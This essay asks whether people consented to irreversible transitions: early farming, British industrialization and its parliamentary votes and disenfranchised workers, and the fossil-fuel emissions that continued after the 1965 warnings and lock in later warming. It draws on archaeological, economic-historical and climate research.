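In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles compared how much food an hour of farming and an hour of foraging produced. Neolithic labour cannot be measured directly, so he used records of recent foragers and of recent farmers with only hand tools, supplemented by archaeological evidence. He counted the labour of dehusking and grinding as well as fieldwork, and subtracted grain saved for seed or lost in storage. Cereal farming returned an average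 of 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, and foraging returned 1,662.

The forager figures vary widely, and the difference is clear in one of Bowles's statistical tests but only borderline in another. But most of the likely biases favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and far better crops than the first farmers had, while recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want. Scarce land among recent farmers would bias the comparison against farming, so Bowles raised their yields by about 8% to allow for it.

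Bowles argues that people could take up farming even though it was less productive than foraging, because a forager doesn't compare the two as a whole. She compares an hour in a garden with her least rewarding hour of foraging, perhaps one spent digging up small, bitter roots, and the garden may well yield more. This explains only a little farming, because someone who has already given up the bitter roots would next have to give up the best hunting. Bowles explains full-time farming by competition between groups. In a few places with unusual soil or scarce game, farming was worth doing full-time, and those farmers had more children and could field more fighters than their neighbours, so farming could spread without making any farmer's life easier.

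Skeletons provide more direct evidence of health. In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, in which specialists on different regions compared the bones and teeth of people from before and after the adoption of farming. Health declined in 19 of the 21 societies in the volume, according to a 2011 review by Mummert, Esche and colleagues, *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (discussed in Discover's *grain disease and innovation*). Infections, dental disease and nutritional deficiencies all increased. Along the Nile, the share of people with defects in their tooth enamel, which indicate illness or hunger in childhood, rose from about 40% to 70% as farming began, according to *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (2025).

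James Wood and colleagues raised a serious problem with such evidence in 1992. A child who dies within days of an infection leaves undamaged bones, whereas one who survives a long illness carries its marks into adulthood. The village with more damaged skeletons could therefore have been the healthier one. Recent work gives some support to the older view that one kind of damage, porous lesions in the skull, indicates poor health. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (2025) reports that living people who both forage and farm have these lesions too, and that the lesions predict markers of immune function in adults.

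Height avoids some of this trouble, but it also depends on genes. Farmers who migrated into Europe carried different genes from the hunter-gatherers already there, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) describes a sharp fall in genetically predicted height as farming arrived. Europeans could therefore have become shorter on average without childhood conditions getting worse.

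Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. For 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared height estimated from the long bones with height predicted from ancient DNA. Relative to the height their genes predicted, people of the Neolithic, the period in which farming began, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than people who lived before it (P = 0.040). Height recovered steadily over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. The result is fairly fragile because only 23 of the 167 lived before farming, the genetic score explained about 8% of the variation in height, and the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.120) when the researchers allowed more fully for ancestry.

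Stock and colleagues looked for the same decline in a much larger sample of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions, though without DNA. In several regions people had begun to shrink before anyone farmed, so farming can't be the whole cause. In the Levant, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, then stayed the same height for 6,000 years. Body size was also stable in China, where people likewise domesticated their own crops and lived for a long time on a mixture of wild and cultivated food. The harm seems to have been worse where farming arrived more abruptly. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) reports impaired growth in Central and Southeast Europe followed by 6,000 years (around 240 generations) of gradual recovery, based on 407 skeletons.

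Early farmers in many places probably worked harder than their ancestors for a poorer diet, though in a few places they did about as well. The spread of farming is poor evidence that they approved of it, because a practice that raises the birth rate can spread even if everyone who follows it would rather live another way. Being worse off doesn't prove that they farmed against their will, since people willingly make choices that leave them worse off.

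### People who stopped farming

Some communities gave up farming after adopting it. The best-known case is Neolithic Britain. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, use more than 700 radiocarbon dates from crops and edible wild plants to argue that cereals arrived there in about 4000 BC but did not last. On their account, Britons lived largely from livestock between 3300 and 1500 BC and returned to growing crops on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. Bishop, in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, examined the Scottish evidence and concluded that the importance of crops probably varied from place to place, so one account may not fit all of Britain.

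Even in Stevens and Fuller's account, the Britons gave up their fields but kept their herds, so they did not return to living by foraging. The population also fell at the time, and Stevens and Fuller suspect a change in climate. This fits the ratchet, since a smaller population can more easily give up cultivation.

In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott argues that many early farmers fled the states that taxed them. The first states in Mesopotamia appeared thousands of years after people there had begun to farm, and Scott thinks they depended on grain because it is unusually easy to tax. It ripens above ground, all at roughly the same time, and stores well. The states' subjects faced taxes, forced labour and epidemics, and he argues that many who could leave grain farming did so, living instead by herding, foraging or shifting cultivation beyond the state's reach.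 He suggests that some city walls served to keep taxpayers in as well as enemies out. Direct evidence about the earliest runaways is thin, because the scribes worked for the states those people had fled.

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow point out that people in the Fertile Crescent cultivated cereals for about 3,000 years before the crops were fully domesticated, although a few centuries at most should have been enough. They take this as a sign that people deliberately kept farming as one activity among several, for example by sowing on mud left by a river's flood, which needs no ploughing and gives nobody a permanent field to own. If so, communities chose for a long time not to depend much on farming. It's hard to tell from seeds whether people were avoiding dependence or had no need of it, but there is good evidence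 that they lived by a mix of farming and other activities.

All of these reversals were local. A later, better documented one shows what they required. In the eighteenth century the Cheyenne, who had grown maize in villages near the upper Missouri, moved onto the Great Plains and hunted bison on horseback. They could give up farming partly because they were few and the grassland was enormous, and partly because other peoples still farmed. They kept trading for maize with peoples who grew it, and their horses descended from animals that Spanish farmers and soldiers had brought across the Atlantic.

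Humanity could return to foraging only if the land could feed everyone that way. Even if all ice-free land, about 130 million square kilometres, could support foragers at the highest density modelled for Sahul, it would feed only about 74 million people, less than 1% of those alive today. By most estimates, the world's population passed that number during the first millennium BC. The figure is crude, and some coasts and rivers fed many more foragers than others, but it suggests that humanity lost the option of going back well over 2,000 years ago. Nobody at the time could have known this, because nobody knew how many people there were or how much land there was.

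### Whether many small choices add up to consent

The best argument that people consented to farming rests on this long experimental period. Somebody who planted a patch of barley beside a good hunting ground knew roughly what she was taking on, could see how her neighbours had fared and could stop the following year. People did not always start out of need, either. In northeast China they began to settle and cultivate plants in a time of plenty, according to *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions* (2019). Such choices meet the conditions of consent about as well as most choices do now.

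Some of the early choices were probably collective, too. In a band that shares all its food, a lone farmer would have to hand out the grain she meant to keep for seed, so farming on any scale required the others to accept that a crop belonged to whoever had grown it. A band could have discussed and agreed to this, which would count as authorization, but only for its own members and only on that question.

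But she agreed only to a patch of barley. That doesn't mean she agreed to depend on farming permanently, just as a man who lends a friend £20 every week hasn't agreed to support him for life. Thousands of such choices don't add up to agreement either, because none of them was about permanent dependence.

Many people also had no part in these choices. Dense farming populations tended to spread into the territory of sparser foraging ones, and in Britain, Stock and colleagues note, farmers from the continent appear to have replaced the earlier hunter-gatherers. The people they displaced had not agreed to the change, and neither had those who grew up after it became hard to reverse. A woman in a village with ten times as many people as the wild land could feed was, much like Hume's sleeping passenger, free to leave only in the sense that nobody would stop her.

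So nobody consented to agriculture as a permanent condition, for themselves or for others, but this doesn't mean that anyone wronged humanity by failing to ask. Nobody consented to the change from Latin to French either. It came about through millions of people speaking as they pleased, and it would be odd to call it an injustice. People can only be required to get consent if they are able to wait for the answer, and no one could ever have held off agriculture. Some farmers did wrong the foragers they drove off the land. Those farmers could have stopped, but farming would have continued elsewhere.

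## How industrialization proceeded without the votes of those it displaced

Britain was the first country to industrialize, between about 1760 and 1850. Machines driven by water, and later by coal, took over spinning, weaving and much other work, and by 1851 about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. Unlike early farmers, the British had a legislature. Parliament never voted on industrialization as a whole, but it did vote on many parts of it. Few of the people who lost their livelihoods could vote for its members.

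### What Parliament decided

Some of Parliament's votes helped inventors and investors. In 1775, for example, it extended James Watt's steam-engine patent until 1800. Other votes took away rights that poorer people relied on.

Enclosure turned open fields and common land into private holdings. UK Parliament's *Key dates* counts 5,265 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, 3,828 of them from 1750 to 1819. According to UK Parliament, all the Acts together covered about 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England. Parliament usually expected the owners of at least three-quarters of the land by value to agree. One big landowner could therefore outweigh every smallholder in the parish, and a labourer who grazed a cow on the common by custom was not counted.

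The woollen trade had its own laws, some from Tudor times. They limited how many looms a clothier could own, banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on cloth, and required weavers to serve an apprenticeship. Woollen workers wanted the authorities to enforce these laws, but factory masters called the laws archaic, according to Calderdale Council.

In February 1806, weavers in Gloucestershire petitioned the Commons about how the masters had got round the laws. According to the petition, printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the masters failed to get a full repeal and instead obtained a temporary suspension in July 1803. The weavers did not oppose it because they understood that the masters had promised a general revision in the next session. The masters never proposed one, and each year they waited until the session was nearly over, said there was no time for an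 inquiry, and asked for another suspension. The House left the petition on the table. In 1809 Parliament permanently repealed almost 40 of the old enactments, according to *Woollen Manufacture Act 1810*.

If the weavers' account is right, the kind of expiry date Jefferson wanted for laws did little to protect them, because the masters could easily get a law renewed while the weavers had to organize against the masters again every year.

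Next, in July 1814, Parliament abolished the rule that a man must serve seven years' apprenticeship before practising a trade. The rule dated from 1563 and applied to many trades besides weaving. In the debate of 27 April 1814, reported in Hansard, Peter Moore, a member who opposed repeal, counted 300,000 signatures on petitions for keeping the law and no more than 2,000 on petitions against it. William Smith, who represented Norwich, replied that organizers had toured the country telling workers that their privileges were under attack, so he would not have been surprised by twice as many signatures.

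Parliament did listen to the workers to some extent. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, says Parliament gave the weavers' complaints "very full consideration". George Rose, who had introduced the 1809 repeal, chaired a committee on apprenticeship in 1813 and admitted that the petitioners had made "a very strong case". But he also said that more than two or three members rarely attended once the committee had its quorum.

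Parliament acted much faster against machine-breaking. From 1811, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties smashed frames used to knit stockings and lace. Breaking a stocking frame was already punishable by 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, but opponents of a new bill against frame-breaking said no court had convicted anyone of the offence. Sir Samuel Romilly, a campaigner against the death penalty, wanted an inquiry first. According to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, he asked whether any member could say if the rioters resented the machines themselves or ill-treatment by their masters. On 17 February 1812 the Commons approved the bill in principle by 94 votes to 17, without an inquiry.

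The Frame Breaking Act of 20 March 1812 made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame, or to break into a building to do so. It was due to expire in March 1814. Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation in 1813 and restored the death penalty in 1817.

### Who could vote

About 5% of adults in the United Kingdom could vote in 1831 and about 7% in 1833, after the first Reform Act, according to *Elections and the electorate in the Eighteenth Century*. The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* says that the Act increased the electorate of England and Wales from around 366,000 to around 650,000, or about 18% of adult men. The Victorian Web puts the earlier figure at 435,000 but gives nearly the same total after the Act. Estimates for the years before 1832 differ because no register of voters existed. Only 74,638 people voted in England and Wales in 1831, according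 to the University of Warwick, partly because many seats were uncontested.

The 1832 Reform Act did little for most workers. It gave Manchester its first members of Parliament in modern times, but the vote in towns went mainly to men whose homes were worth at least £10 a year in rent. The Act also formally excluded women. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, calculates that at most 16.6% of adult men in the United Kingdom could vote in 1847. In Stoke, a centre of the pottery industry, at most 9% of men qualified as £10 householders, compared with 25% in Lambeth, in London, where rents were higher.

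Defenders of the old system said that people without votes were "virtually represented" by members who shared their interests or looked after the whole nation. This argument has some basis, since legislatures also make binding decisions for children, who can't vote. But it requires members to be reasonably impartial between voters and everyone else. In the 1814 debate on repealing the apprenticeship rules, one speaker said the master manufacturers, who were one side in the dispute, were the people most competent to regulate trade. Two others pointed out that in many towns men gained the vote by completing an apprenticeship, so repeal might reduce the number of voters.

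The petitioners did not speak for every worker. Serjeant Onslow, the lawyer who proposed the repeal, argued that most people in manufacturing had never served a legal apprenticeship. The old law threatened the jobs of these workers, many of them women. Most of these workers had no vote either, and they had less time and money for petitions. So a fair vote in 1814 might have gone against the apprenticed men. Parliament could have been right about apprenticeship and still lacked the standing to decide the matter for people who had no part in electing it.

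### What the displaced workers asked for

The machine-breakers called themselves followers of Ned Ludd, a mythical leader. The modern meaning of "Luddite", someone who dislikes technology, mostly doesn't fit those in the Midlands. Knitters there earned their living on the stocking frame, which was more than 200 years old by 1811. They objected to employers who hired untrained workers, used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from a single sheet of fabric, or paid below the customary rates. They often left alone the frames of employers who kept to those rates.

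The knitters also tried lawful means. In 1812 their leader Gravener Henson promoted a bill to regulate the quality of stockings and stop abuses in how masters paid for them. The Commons passed a weakened version, and the Lords rejected it.

In Yorkshire, the dispute was about the machines themselves. The croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced a shearing frame that needed far fewer of them. They had been willing to bargain. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson describes earlier proposals to introduce the machines gradually while the men found other work, or to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on the unemployed. By March 1812, a letter signed "Ned Ludd" was threatening a Huddersfield manufacturer with violence until Parliament put down "all Machinery hurtful to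 Commonality", a demand that, taken literally, exempted machines that did ordinary people no harm.

The hand-loom weavers of the cotton trade numbered more than 200,000 at their peak in the 1820s. Their trade had grown because mechanical spinning produced more yarn than the existing weavers could use. When pay began to fall, Britain still had few power looms, and the weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage. The MP George Rose introduced a bill for one in 1808 but withdrew it when the Commons proved hostile. By the 1830s, power looms were a serious threat, and some weavers wanted a tax on them. Others supported a plan for local wage-setting boards, which the Commons rejected in 1835.

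Most of these workers were asking for better terms, though some wanted to keep particular machines out. If they had been able to vote, Britain would probably still have industrialized, but more slowly and with more help for those who lost their trades.

### Who gained, and when

The government thought the machine-breakers had misunderstood their own interests. In the Lords debate on the Frame-Breaking bill, reported in Hansard, the Lord Chancellor said that improvements in machinery benefited the men. Lord Lauderdale added that each improvement increased the demand for labour within "a very short time". The poet Byron, in his first speech in the House, described starving men whose work one new frame could do. He conceded that the frames might do no harm when trade was good, but in 1812 the war had closed export markets and goods were rotting in warehouses.

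Wage records suggest that Lauderdale was right about the long run but badly wrong about the timing. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which measure what earnings could buy, rose by only 12% in Charles Feinstein's index. Allen finds no growth in real wages between 1800 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, at about the time wages began to catch up.

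Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy. New machines raised the demand for capital, so profits went up. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of this extra income, and by mid-century Britain had enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Population growth also contributed, since the pause disappears when Allen removes it from the model. He concludes that wages could not have kept pace with productivity from the start, because only larger profits would have paid for the investment.

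If he is right, workers in 1810 went without higher pay so that their grandchildren could have it. Rawls thought that poor generations should save less than rich ones, and these workers had no say in whether to make the sacrifice. Other economists put more weight on bad harvests, the war with France and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high. Their explanation would make the pause less necessary, though a Parliament dominated by landowners passed the Corn Laws too.

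Other economic historians are more optimistic than Feinstein. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1983 that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Gregory Clark believes that workers' real incomes rose faster than output per person during the industrial revolution. Allen replies that Clark's price index is worse than Feinstein's in some respects, and that even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. Feinstein's low figure is therefore disputed, and the disagreement is partly about how much workers gained before 1840.

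Averages also hide the people who did worst. A cotton hand-loom weaver earned more than 20 shillings a week in about 1805 and around 6 by the early 1830s. Food prices fell over the same period, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

Evidence on health is mostly bleak. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that life expectancy at birth in cities of more than 100,000 people outside London fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. The national figure was about 41. Military records also show that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s, but this evidence is weaker because the army relied on volunteers. When civilian jobs pay well, the men who enlist tend to be poorer and shorter, so average height in the army can fall even if average height in the population doesn't.

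Madison argued that people owe something for the improvements they inherit. That may well apply to an engineer born in 1870, but it doesn't apply to a weaver who was 30 in 1812, because he bore the costs himself and had probably died or grown too old to work before wages rose.

### How competition made the change binding

Machines spread partly because any firm that refused them could go bankrupt. If one mill makes a piece of cloth by hand for 10 shillings and its neighbour makes the same piece by steam for 8, the first can't sell at a profit once the second lowers its price below 10. John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer in Todmorden, led the campaign in Parliament for wage boards out of sympathy for the hand-loom weavers, but his own firm still filled a large shed with power looms. A law covering every mill would have let him act on his principles without losing his customers, but he could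 not pass one alone.

After rioters destroyed spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates resolved that a national ban would only drive the machines abroad. AI developers now make a similar argument about their rivals. The magistrates were partly right. Parliament prohibited skilled artisans from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 and helped build a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island from memory. Most of Europe still took decades to catch up, so Britain could probably have afforded a sixpenny tax on machine-finished cloth, at least for a while, even if it could not have stopped the machines from spreading.

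Countries that industrialized later had less choice. In July 1853, US Navy Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamships, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's rulers knew that Britain had used steamships to help defeat China a decade earlier. Abe Masahiro, the head of the shogun's council, took the unusual step of asking the regional lords for their opinions. The lords disagreed with one another, and the government had no navy that could enforce a refusal. It signed a first treaty in 1854, and in 1858 it accepted others that limited Japan's control over its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

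The leaders who took power in Japan in 1868 adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army". They imported machinery, opened a model silk mill at Tomioka in 1872, and paid for much of their programme with a land tax that fell heavily on farmers. Farmers rioted, and in 1877 the government cut the tax from 3% to 2.5% of the land's assessed value. Japan held its first national election in 1890, when about 1% of the population could vote. By then nobody could seriously propose giving up industry, because Japan had industrialized to keep its independence and would have put that independence at risk by going back.

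Japan's leaders chose to industrialize, and most of them thought it was the right choice. But foreign warships had made refusing so dangerous that their choice is little evidence of whether they would have wanted industry without that threat. Japanese farmers had even less choice, because their own government imposed industrialization on them.

### Ratification, or only a say over the terms

British workers eventually gained some control over industry. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children, and paid inspectors to enforce the rules. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. Workers had campaigned hard for both laws, but most still could not vote for the Parliament that passed them, and they had help from landowners and sympathetic employers such as Fielden.

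The Chartists, a mass movement of working people, wanted the vote. In 1842 they presented a petition with more than three million signatures, and the Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing them. Parliament extended the vote to many urban workers in 1867 and to many rural ones in 1884. All men over 21 could vote from 1918, and all women over 21 from 1928.

One could argue that these voters ratified industrialization, since no large party ever proposed to undo it and workers used their votes to ask for shorter hours, safer mines and better pay. Many people had also chosen industrial life for themselves, moving to the towns for wages that were generally higher than on farms, even though the towns were unhealthy. This is reasonable evidence that many of them preferred a factory job to their actual alternatives, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen the change that produced those alternatives.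 Their votes for better conditions don't show this either, just as a union can negotiate pay at a steelworks without agreeing that the owners were right to build it over its members' village.

Some workers did try to leave. From 1845 the Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor sold shares in a company that would buy estates and divide them into small farms, which subscribers could win in a ballot. About 70,000 people subscribed, many of them from industrial towns. The company settled only about 250 of them before Parliament wound it up in 1851. It had legal trouble and poor accounts, but it also faced a shortage of land. Even at three acres a household, farms for four million families would have taken 12 million acres, about a third of the land in England and Wales and a much larger share of the land fit for crops.

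The population of England and Wales doubled from about 9 million in 1801 to 18 million in 1851, and reached 26 million by 1881. A growing share of its food came from abroad, and exports of manufactured goods helped pay for it. A miner who first voted in 1885 could help decide how many hours he worked underground, but no candidate could have offered him a Britain without mines, because the country could no longer have fed its people without them.

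## How fossil fuels committed later generations

Britain ran its steam engines on coal, and the countries that industrialized after it also burned coal, and later oil and natural gas. Burning these fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the climate for many centuries. The people who built the first coal-fired mills could not have consented to this warming because they did not know it would happen. But most of the fuel was burned much later, after scientists had warned governments and oil companies.

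### The warning of 1965

Scientists suspected that burning fossil fuels would warm the Earth long before they could measure the effect. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C, but he expected this to take many centuries and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. In 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar argued that the warming had already begun, but few of his colleagues believed him. A voter who asked about the risk that year would have heard a plausible theory backed by very little data.

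Charles Keeling and others began collecting better data in 1958, when they started measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole. By 1963 the concentration had risen by 1.36%, which meant that about half of what people released from fossil fuels was staying in the air. Keeling and four other scientists reported this to President Lyndon Johnson in an appendix to *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by his Science Advisory Committee. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls the appendix the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policy-makers.

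The five scientists expected the air to hold about 25% more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in the nineteenth century. Drawing on a 1963 calculation, they estimated that this could warm the Earth's surface by 0.6 to 4°C, depending on what happened to humidity. They acknowledged that the calculation left out the heat that rising air carries upward, so it probably exaggerated the warming. They also noted that the world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, even though more than 40% of the carbon dioxide increase from fossil fuels had happened in those years. They concluded that the changes in climate "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings", but that nobody could yet quantify them. They discussed only ways of offsetting the warming, such as scattering reflective particles over the oceans for about $500 million a year, and did not suggest burning less fuel.

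The appendix supplied much of the information that consent requires. It explained the mechanism, gave a range and described what scientists still had to find out. Johnson released the report, and the government sold copies for $1.25, but probably few Americans outside science ever heard of the appendix. Johnson's staff had less excuse for not knowing about it, because his science adviser told his chief domestic adviser that a panel was studying the greenhouse effect, in a July 1965 memo that DeSmog (2024) describes.

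According to the President's Science Advisory Committee, people released about 324 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in the hundred years to 1959. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) projected 38.1 billion tonnes for 2025 alone, so at the current rate people release as much every eight and a half years. People released roughly four-fifths of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels after Johnson received the committee's report, so although ignorance explains why they began burning these fuels, it doesn't explain most of the emissions.

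### What Exxon's scientists projected

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested 16 projections of global temperature that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. Ten of the 16, or 63%, were statistically consistent with the temperatures that followed. Some documents contained several projections, and counting each graph or table only once gives ten out of 12, or 83%. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of academic and government models from the period.

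This success shows that Exxon's managers had information about as good as anyone's, but not that they knew in 1982 that the projections would turn out right. In public, the company made the science sound much weaker. A 1988 internal memo recommended that it "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. The company's own scientists had estimated in the early 1980s that the warming would become detectable around 2000, and the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had reported a human influence on the climate in 1995.

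Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. Five of the 12 documents were published scientific papers, so the company did not keep all of its science secret. The stronger complaint is that it told the public something different from what its scientists were telling its managers. A patient's consent to surgery counts for less if the surgeon dismissed a known risk as speculation, even if the patient could have read about the risk in a library.

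It is harder to say how much difference an honest oil industry would have made. Governments had their own advisers, and in 1992 most of them signed a treaty aimed at preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Annual emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since then.

Well-informed voters have sometimes chosen to keep emissions higher. In June 2021, after a long public debate, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and air tickets, although they approved a different climate law two years later. But they could consent only for themselves, not for the foreigners and later generations whom Swiss emissions will also affect.

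### How plants, roads and institutions lock in carbon

By 1965, giving up fossil fuels would already have been very expensive. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) named this condition and argued that technologies and the institutions around them had grown up together, each making the other harder to replace.

One of his examples is the petrol car. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed the least promising replacement for the horse because it was noisy, dirty, complicated and dangerous. Inventors were also building steam and electric vehicles. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene for lamps, and a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race helped persuade the carmaker Ransom Olds to switch to petrol. As sales grew, factories produced petrol cars more cheaply, mechanics learned to repair them and drivers came to trust them. More drivers also meant more filling stations and roads,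 which made the next car more useful. Economists call these effects increasing returns, and they can keep a technology ahead even if a rival would have turned out better with the same investment.

Institutions then strengthened the car's position. Cement companies, brickmakers, the rubber industry and motoring clubs lobbied the US government for roads, and universities set up departments of highway engineering. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) counts habits and social norms as a further source of lock-in. A woman who lives 20 miles from her job in a suburb without buses can't easily give up driving, whatever she thinks about the climate. She might replace her car within 15 years, but the suburb could last for a century.

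Unruh regarded lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Recent car sales support his view, since electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. France showed much earlier that a rich country could change part of its energy system quickly. It began a large nuclear programme in 1974 to reduce its dependence on imported oil, and by 1990 reactors supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. Other governments could have done something similar after 1965, but probably at a high price, and many of their citizens would have objected to the reactors.

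### Committed emissions

One way to measure this lock-in is to add up committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it normally until it wears out. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates 658 billion tonnes for the power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings that existed in 2018, more than half of it from electricity. This estimate assumes, for example, that a power plant lasts 40 years and a car 15. Power plants that companies had proposed or begun to build would add another 188 billion. In 2022 the IPCC gave nearly the same figures, about 660 billion tonnes for existing equipment and 850 billion with planned equipment included.

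Tong and colleagues found that almost half of the world's fossil-fuelled generating capacity had started up after 2004, nearly four decades after Johnson received his warning. The Collingridge dilemma therefore fits only part of this history. People already depended on fossil fuels when the warning came in 1965, but they built most of today's plants afterwards. China accounted for 41% of the committed emissions, because its coal plants were on average 11 years old, compared with about 40 in the United States. In 2005 hundreds of millions of Chinese people were still very poor, and wind and solar power cost far more than coal, so it would be unfair to blame this construction simply on disregard for the future.

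Committed emissions are less fixed than the term suggests. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* stresses that companies can avoid much of them by cancelling new coal plants and closing old ones early. Tong and colleagues calculate that running existing power plants and factories for five years less would avoid 70 to 100 billion tonnes of emissions. In their most extreme cases, total committed emissions could be as low as 226 billion tonnes or as high as 1,479 billion. Power plants and factories account for over 75% of committed emissions but less than a quarter of the equipment's total value of roughly $22 trillion, so closing them early would cost far less per tonne than scrapping cars.

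It is fairly easy to convert these tonnes into degrees because, as *Shipping and the Paris climate agreement* explains, warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever released. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans also get worse at absorbing carbon and heat, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. If E is the amount released, in billions of tonnes, the warming is therefore

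ΔT ≈ 0.45°C × E / 1,000

For 658 billion tonnes, this gives 0.45 × 0.658, or about 0.3°C. The IPCC's likely range for the 0.45 figure is 0.27 to 0.63, which gives about 0.2 to 0.4°C. Part of this warming has already happened, because people have released more than 250 billion tonnes since 2018, but companies have also built more plants.

By the same formula, the 324 billion tonnes emitted before 1960 contributed about 0.15°C of warming, and the roughly 1,500 billion tonnes emitted since 1965 contributed nearly 0.7°C.

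Researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether existing fossil fuel equipment was enough to push warming past 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* (Smith, Forster and colleagues, 2019) estimated a 64% chance of staying below that limit if owners immediately began replacing equipment with clean alternatives as it wore out, and if emissions of other greenhouse gases also fell. Owners did not do this. By 2025, according to Future Earth, the world could emit only 170 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before using up its budget for 1.5°C, or about four years of emissions.

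### Warming that outlasts the fuel

Closing a power plant early doesn't remove the carbon dioxide it has already released. In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon and colleagues modelled what would happen if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether. The oceans would slowly absorb the gas, but after a thousand years the air would typically still hold about 40% of the excess it held at the peak. Temperatures would barely fall, because while less carbon dioxide would trap less heat, the warmed oceans would also draw less heat out of the air. Sea level would keep rising for centuries as the deep water warmed and expanded.

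Later research broadly supports this, and also suggests that temperatures would stop rising soon after net carbon dioxide emissions reached zero. Most further warming therefore depends on what people burn from now on, but the warming that past emissions have already caused is very hard to reverse.

People could in principle take the carbon dioxide out again. Even at $100 a tonne, much less than it costs with today's machines, removing 658 billion tonnes would cost about $66 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output, and people would also have to store the gas safely. Lost species would still not return, and melted ice sheets would take a very long time to regrow. A wealthier society might pay for the removal over a century or two, but a poor country whose coast is flooding can't.

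Britain has stopped burning coal for electricity, but the warming it caused remains. On 30 September 2024 the country closed its last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, 142 years after the first one opened in London. Coal still supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and most customers would not have noticed the change. The news site Carbon Brief estimates that British coal power stations released a total of 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By the formula above, they warmed the world by about 0.005°C. This is a tiny amount, but it came from one use of one fuel in one country, and people in 2500 will probably still live with most of it.

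Britain gave up only coal power and still gets about three-quarters of its energy from fossil fuels. BritCham Singapore's *CO2 to hit record in 2025* (2025) reports that 35 economies have cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing, but these account for only 27% of the world's fossil emissions. Fossil fuels supplied roughly 80% of the world's energy when Seto and colleagues wrote in 2016, and about the same share in 2024. Solar and wind provided more than 17% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025). But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, and emissions from coal, oil and gas all rose that year.

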